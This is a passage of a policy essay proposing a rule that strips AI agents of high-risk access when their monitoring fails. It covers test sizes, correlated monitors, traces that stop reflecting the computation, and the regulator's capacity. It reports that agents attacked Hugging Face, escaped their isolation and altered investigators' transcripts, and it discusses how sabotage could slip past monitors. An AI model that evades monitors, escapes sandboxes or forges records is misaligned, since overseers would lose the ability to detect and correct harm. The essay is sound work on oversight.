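Plants and banks can largely meet their defaults with money. A plant that buys 60 extra allowances leaves fewer for other polluters, and extra capital absorbs a loss that a bank's model failed to predict. But a payment doesn't remove a flaw that an agent has hidden in security software, so defaults for AI would have to limit what the agent can do.

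Narrower permissions are the closest equivalent to the standardised approach, because they depend on what an agent can reach and not on what it intends. An agent that normally repairs live servers could lose its passwords and work on a sealed copy, with engineers testing each change before they install it. This works only if the agent can't get around the restriction, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation.

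Human approval lets an agent stay more useful. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the company needs about 42 people working eight-hour days. If only 200 of those actions can do serious damage, such as deleting data or changing who has access to a system, one person can check them all in under seven hours. Approval works best for actions that look harmful, because a reviewer with two minutes and no reasoning trace is unlikely to find a subtle flaw in a long program.

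With staged access, a new model starts with a few users or short tasks, and the developer widens its use as the monitor passes further tests. If the monitor later does worse, the developer narrows access again, much as a bank's capital multiplier rises when its losses exceed its risk model's forecasts more often. This approach suits a gradual decline in monitoring, but it requires frequent tests.

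A regulator can also delay a model's release until the developer shows that it can monitor the model, much as the EU Code tells developers not to proceed if they find the risks unacceptable. Delaying release does not restrict agents running inside the company, such as those that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI's trace monitoring was off. Under a rule like Part 75, the monitored share of those agents' tasks would have been zero, so the strictest restrictions would have applied before they started.

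The Basel figures can help a regulator decide when to tighten restrictions. If testers plant 250 independent sabotage attempts and fail any monitor that misses five or more, a monitor with a 1% miss rate has a 10.8% chance of failing, and one with a 3% miss rate has a 12.8% chance of passing. A bank has only about 250 trading days a year, but testers can plant as many attempts as their resources allow. With 1,000 attempts and a limit of 18 misses, both error rates fall to about 1%.

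### Objections to strict defaults

Strict defaults have drawbacks, some of which fall on firms that have done nothing wrong. A good monitor will sometimes fail a test, and restricting an agent can cause harm if, for example, it was repairing security holes. Firms may also give up trying to pass a demanding test. ISDA, the derivatives trade body, warned in a statement on Mondo Visione that the complexity of American proposals could "choke off the use of internal models altogether". An AI developer might similarly stop trying to improve its monitor and accept restricted agents permanently.

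This objection is much weaker under an approach like Part 75's, which penalizes plants with good records only lightly for short gaps. A regulator could likewise let a developer with a well-tested monitor keep running its agents for a day while it repairs a fault, then restrict them in steps. An agent that repairs security holes could keep working with a person approving each change. The restrictions could also end sooner than they do for a bank, since testers can rerun a large set of planted attempts without waiting a year for new results. If a developer still preferred permanent restrictions, the public would lose some useful services but would not be relying on a monitor that didn't work.

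A burdensome default also creates pressure to declare the monitoring adequate. Developers would dispute bad results, and a regulator might put off acting, as the FCA did with LIBOR. Automatic defaults reduce this pressure because nobody has to declare whether the monitoring is adequate. The count determines the bank's multiplier, and any missing day is held against the bank. An AI rule could similarly treat a monitor as failed unless it had recently passed a test run by someone other than the developer.

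But firms can then press for a weaker test. The American grace period and the European relaxation both weaken the attribution test without any official having to call a bad model good. An AI regulator would have to resist pressure to make the planted attempts easier to catch or to allow more misses, probably from the same companies that supply much of its technical knowledge.

Less careful rivals are a harder problem. Within one country, a default favours careful developers, because those with working monitors keep their agents' full permissions while the others lose them. But it can put those developers at a disadvantage against rivals in countries without such a rule. The EU eased its market risk rules for banks because other major jurisdictions were late with theirs. It aimed to avoid "significant competitive disadvantages" for EU banks, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov.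 Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, said that Europe's banks "must be able to compete on equal terms with their international peers", according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (2026). Regulators eased these bank capital rules despite years of international negotiation, so they could easily do the same with AI rules.

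A government could reduce the disadvantage by applying the same default to every model sold in its market, including foreign ones. It would have less control over research inside foreign companies and over models that anyone can download. It could also copy the EU and compensate firms for the cost while still requiring the tests, perhaps by paying for part of a second monitor. The compensation should not include lifting the restrictions to match a rival, because that would leave the unmonitored agents with full access.

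## Drafting a monitoring requirement that can lose a technique

A rule that restricts unmonitored agents has to define adequate monitoring in a way that still works if developers lose the technique they use today. The clause below is the author's own illustration of one way to write that definition. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are examples.

### A model clause

1. Purpose. People must be able to notice serious, unauthorised harm by an AI agent soon enough to limit it.
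2. Result. A developer may give an agent high-risk access only while the system that monitors the agent's real work misses fewer than 1% of serious harmful attempts of each kind in the Schedule, and keeps false alarms within the Schedule's limit. This Part covers research, testing and internal use as well as products.
3. Methods. The Schedule lists the monitoring methods that the regulator accepts, the evidence each one reads, the kinds of high-risk access, and the test for Part 2. The regulator may amend the Schedule without amending this clause.
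4. Equivalence. A developer may use an unlisted method if it passes the same test on attempts that the developer has not seen, including attempts that leave no sign in the reasoning trace. An independent tester must run the test, and the regulator must decide within 60 days.
5. Triggers. Part 6 applies to an agent if:
   - its monitor stops running, or the evidence the monitor reads is missing, for more than 24 hours in any 30 days;
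   - its monitoring system fails the test, or has not passed one in the last 45 days; or
   - the regulator finds from other evidence that the system no longer achieves the result in Part 2. The regulator must publish a decision within 30 days of receiving such evidence.
6. Default. The agent loses its high-risk access, except for actions that a person approves one at a time. Access returns when the monitoring system passes a new test.
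7. Records. The developer must keep the original traces, actions and monitor results for five years, where no agent can alter them, along with a working copy of the model. After a failed test, it must re-examine the agent's work since the last pass.
8. Review. The regulator must review the Schedule every six months and this clause every two years. A method leaves the Schedule after 12 months unless the regulator renews it.

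High-risk access might include the ability to change live servers, move money or edit the developer's own research code. The Schedule's list of methods could begin like this:

| Method | Evidence it reads | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of traces and actions | Traces, actions | Must do better with traces than without them |
| Monitor of actions only | Actions, server logs | Developer keeps the logs on a separate computer |
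| Activation probe | Internal activations | Only alongside another listed method |

The middle column tells the regulator which methods could fail together.

### Where the parts come from

The purpose mentions harm and leaves out traces to avoid tying new evidence to what the old test would have found, as the Credible Evidence rule did. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly defines monitorability without naming a technique. A stated purpose also helps when the wording doesn't cover a case. Under the European Commission's chapter of the EU Code, readers are to interpret the chapter in light of its objective because AI is developing so quickly.

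Like the American ban on defeat devices, Part 2 applies to ordinary use as well as to the official test. It covers research and testing because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises a New York Times article that found the attack fell into a murky area for enforcement, since the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The monitor also has to run on all of the agent's work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), by monika_j and Hobbhahn, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. The first claim they would test is that monitors cover every internal use. Whether the monitors would detect a rogue agent is a separate claim.

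The Schedule borrows from the EPA's rules for fine-particle monitors, which name one method and provide a way to approve others. It also follows the dissent in the Chrysler case by fixing the limit in law and letting the test change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three US government workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage, so the test will have to change.

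Part 4 requires attempts that leave no sign in the trace because a new method can depend on the old one without anyone intending it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes on a model's activations to detect steps in its reasoning about insecure code, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes worked well, but classifiers that read only the text of the trace did about as well. The model was rereading its own trace during the test, so the probes may have been detecting what was already written there. A regulator that approved such a probe as a replacement for traces could lose the probe and the traces at the same time. The T640 particle monitor is the reason for testing again after approval.

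The triggers for silent failure are based on two precedents. Researchers checked the diesel smoke test by trying it on faulty filters, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had the power to declare LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark, unrepresentative. The FCA took years to use that power, so the draft requires the regulator to decide by a deadline.

The Schedule also checks whether traces improve the monitor's performance. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a prompt included a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and a monitor had to determine whether the claim had changed the model's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule that used only the final answer, so the result was no evidence that the traces had helped. A developer whose monitor does no better with traces could still pass the test in Part 2, but it would have to register the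 monitor as one that reads only actions and could no longer cite traces in its safety case.

The default combines Part 75, which enters an unfavourable figure for missing hours, with the Basel rule that moves a trading desk to the standardised approach. The duty to keep original records is based on the T640 case, in which the EPA could correct old readings because it still had them. The Hugging Face investigation is a reason to keep more than text. Henry recounts that investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR found agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, though METR couldn't rule out better forgeries it had missed. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI said it was no longer available.

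The EU Code already requires developers to keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. The Code warns that information about an incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns what happened. Part 7 would also require the developer to keep a working copy of the model and protect it from theft.

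### How many planted attempts are enough

A monitor that catches all of 100 planted attempts may still miss about 3% of attempts, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more at that confidence takes about 300 attempts without a miss. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the false endorsement had changed the answer in only 11 of the 22 cases. Even if those 11 were a random sample, the monitor could miss up to 24% of such cases, at the same confidence.

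A test that allows no misses would also fail very good monitors. If a monitor misses only one attempt in 1,000, it has a 74% chance of catching 300 out of 300. But Part 2 sets a limit for each kind of attempt, and if the Schedule lists ten kinds, the chance of a perfect score on all ten is only 5%. A larger test with a few permitted misses works much better:

| Attempts of each kind | Misses allowed | Chance that a 1% miss rate passes, for one kind | Chance that a 0.1% miss rate passes, for all ten kinds |
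|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 96% |

The last row needs 10,000 attempts in total. Testers can automate most of the work, but they would have to keep inventing different attempts, since the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They might reasonably run the full test twice a year and a smaller one each month.

### Two monitors that read the same trace

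A developer might try to meet the limit by combining two monitors that each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, both monitors will miss 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1). But if both read the same trace, they could miss the same attempts, leaving the combined miss rate at 10%.

Suppose that 8% of sabotage attempts leave no sign in the trace. Both monitors miss all of these, and each misses about 2.2% of the others, which brings its total to 10%. Together they miss just over 8%, eight times the 1% the developer would expect from multiplying the two rates.

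Part 2 therefore sets a limit for the whole monitoring system, and testers count the attempts that get past every monitor in it. Pairing a trace monitor with one that reads only actions should help, but their failures wouldn't be fully independent either, because both might miss a subtle flaw in a long program.

### If traces vanish in a new architecture

Suppose a developer trains a model that reasons in its internal activations and writes no trace. The model starts without high-risk access because it has never passed the test in Part 2. With no trace to monitor, the developer can try monitoring the model's actions, perhaps with a probe as well. If that system misses 12% of planted flaws in code, the model can draft documents or work on a sealed copy of the company's software, but it can't change live servers unless a person approves each action.

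The clause works as intended here because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. But it takes effect only after the developer has paid for training, as supporters of architecture limits would object. The 60-day deadline in Part 4 could also add to the pressure on a regulator that is still unsure.

### If traces remain but stop reflecting the computation

Suppose instead that the traces look normal but the system's true miss rate rises from 0.1% to 4% over six months. At 4%, a monthly test with 300 attempts would produce about 12 misses, so the regulator would almost certainly notice at the next test. The agent would lose its high-risk access, and the developer would have to re-examine up to 45 days of work using logs and the software the agent wrote, since the traces from that period may be misleading.

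A failed test doesn't show whether the fault lies in the traces or the monitor. In Li and colleagues' study of insecure code, a panel of language models judged another model's security analyses. The panel had the code, the trace, the final answer and a correct reference answer, but it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people with the same information agreed with each other much more often than the panel agreed with either of them, so the panel's problem was in using the information, not in lacking it. The clause leaves the choice of repair to the developer, who may need a better monitor more than better traces.

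The test could also miss the failure, which is probably the clause's most serious weakness. An agent told to commit sabotage may write out a plan that an agent sabotaging for its own reasons would leave out. Telling the agent to hide its plan, and adding tests in which it isn't told to commit sabotage, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Traces could also stop reflecting the computation while the monitoring system keeps passing its tests, because it can detect misbehavior from the agent's actions alone. The agent would then keep its access. That seems right for preventing harm, but investigators would have less evidence after an incident.

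### If a better internal method appears

A developer may eventually build a probe that detects sabotage in a model's activations more reliably than any trace monitor. The developer could apply under Part 4 without waiting for a new law. The tester would run the probe, the old monitor and a simple text classifier on the same sabotage attempts. If the probe did well only where the text classifier did, the regulator would record it as dependent on traces. If the probe also caught attempts that left no sign in the trace, the regulator could list it as a separate method.

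The developer could then stop monitoring traces, but the regulator should first require it to run both monitors side by side for some months, as states ran filters beside the T640.

### What each view would change

Supporters of prescriptive rules would add a Part that applies before training. It would limit a model's opaque serial depth to several times that of a named public model, and forbid developers from showing traces to whatever grades the model. The clause would set the limit and the Schedule would set out how to calculate depth, so that the regulator could correct the calculation without removing the limit. This Part would mostly prevent the first of the three situations. But it would make the third harder, because a developer with an excellent probe would still have to keep the old architecture. A ban on grading traces could also block useful training. The Frontier Model Forum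 accepts that supervising a model's individual reasoning steps might be the right approach even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

Supporters of outcome-based rules would keep Part 2 and its test but delete the list of methods. Any system that passed the test would be acceptable, so the rule would not need a separate equivalence procedure. They would also object to restricting an agent because a trace is missing if another monitor still achieves the result. The draft partly addresses this objection, since a developer can avoid the first trigger by having an action-only monitor tested and ready.

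Under the third view, that developers should justify and disclose, each developer would propose its own miss rate for each agent and defend it in a safety case. Li and colleagues offer a format for this, called a licensing statement. It lists the property the developer claims, the evidence examined, and each link in the argument, marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits an AI tutor. The evidence permits the university to use a monitor to flag answers that a false appeal to authority may have changed, on cases like those tested, but not to show students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. Such statements would improve the draft under any of the three views, though they can't replace a limit if developers set their own standards too low.

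### Who amends the Schedule, and how fast

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter published advice on keeping it current. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, so that developers know when to expect changes. These reviews would take evidence from independent experts and others but needn't be as thorough as the original nine months of drafting. In "very rare and exceptional cases", the Commission could also make emergency updates that take effect immediately. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

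Two years suits the main clause but is too long for a list of techniques, given how quickly Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found monitorability weakening in 2026. The draft therefore has the regulator review the Schedule every six months and drops any method the regulator doesn't renew. If officials are too busy or too cautious to act, an outdated method lapses instead of staying in force.

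The regulator should be able to use emergency powers only to tighten the rules. If it learned that a widely used monitor had a serious gap, it could remove the monitor from the Schedule the same day, and the default would apply to agents that relied on it. The removal would expire after 90 days unless the regulator confirmed it after consultation. Adding a method or making the test easier would always go through the ordinary process, because a delay in those changes leaves an agent restricted instead of unmonitored. When the regulator changes the test, it should run the old and new versions on the same monitors and publish both results, so that everyone can see whether the standard has become weaker.

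The regulator would make the final decision but would need technical advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, though the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. The EU chairs also wanted the AI Office to have a foresight unit, because nobody there was responsible for following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the office.

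### Is the draft too vague?

The EU Code leaves developers a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that, as a result, they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their evaluations of biological risk hard to compare. The model clause avoids some of this inconsistency by giving every developer the same limit and test.

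"Serious" harm and "soon enough to limit it" are still vague and could mean different things to a developer and a regulator. The Schedule can define them with examples, such as any attempt to copy a model out of the company or to disable a monitor. It should also set a baseline that a score must beat. In Li and colleagues' study of insecure code, the panel's labels for one model's analyses matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

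### Could a regulator run it?

The EU chairs assumed that the Code's rules on systemic risk would apply to 5 to 15 developers. Ten developers, each with three monitoring systems tested monthly, would need 360 tests a year. If officials spent 40 hours on each test, choosing the attempts and checking the results, they would need 14,400 hours a year, or about nine full-time staff.

The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in September, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises, and the chairs had recommended 100. Nine out of 40 is a heavy commitment for one clause, and hiring more would be difficult. Rao and colleagues list a shortage of suitable staff among the main obstacles to monitoring. *From Code to Compliance*, a study by the European think tank interface, says that the Code's success now depends on the office's ability to implement it, which includes building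 capacity and creating a way to update the Code.

Independent testers could do most of the testing. monika_j and Hobbhahn report that a first pilot with evaluators working inside a developer, OpenAI, has been announced. Such evaluators would see much more than a regulator reading a file, but they would depend on the developer for access, so the regulator should choose them and repeat a few of their tests itself. The European Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The newsletter also covers an open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the EU needs its own capacity to verify developers' claims because the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

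### Would developers know where they stand?

A Schedule that can change every six months makes planning harder. A developer might spend a year building a monitor around a listed method, only to have the regulator delist that method. Ordinary amendments should therefore take effect only after a notice period, perhaps 90 days, and no developer should face a penalty for relying on a method while it was listed.

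The regulator could also presume that a developer complies with Part 2 while it uses a listed method and passes the test. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code already does something similar for company management. It requires clear responsibility for risk, then sets out an arrangement that developers can adopt to comply. Guidance can settle smaller doubts about a rule without an amendment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Measure 8.1 from its wording, context and purpose, and turns it into a detailed checklist.

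The presumption would have to end when other evidence shows that the monitor isn't working. Otherwise the clause would repeat Alabama's mistake with Method 9, where the named test kept accurate evidence out of court. A developer might reasonably complain that it can pass the official test and still lose its agent's access. The clause can soften this by restricting the agent after a failed test without fining the developer, since even a good monitor will sometimes fail by chance. Fines would be reserved for developers that ignored the restriction, altered records or hid a known failure.
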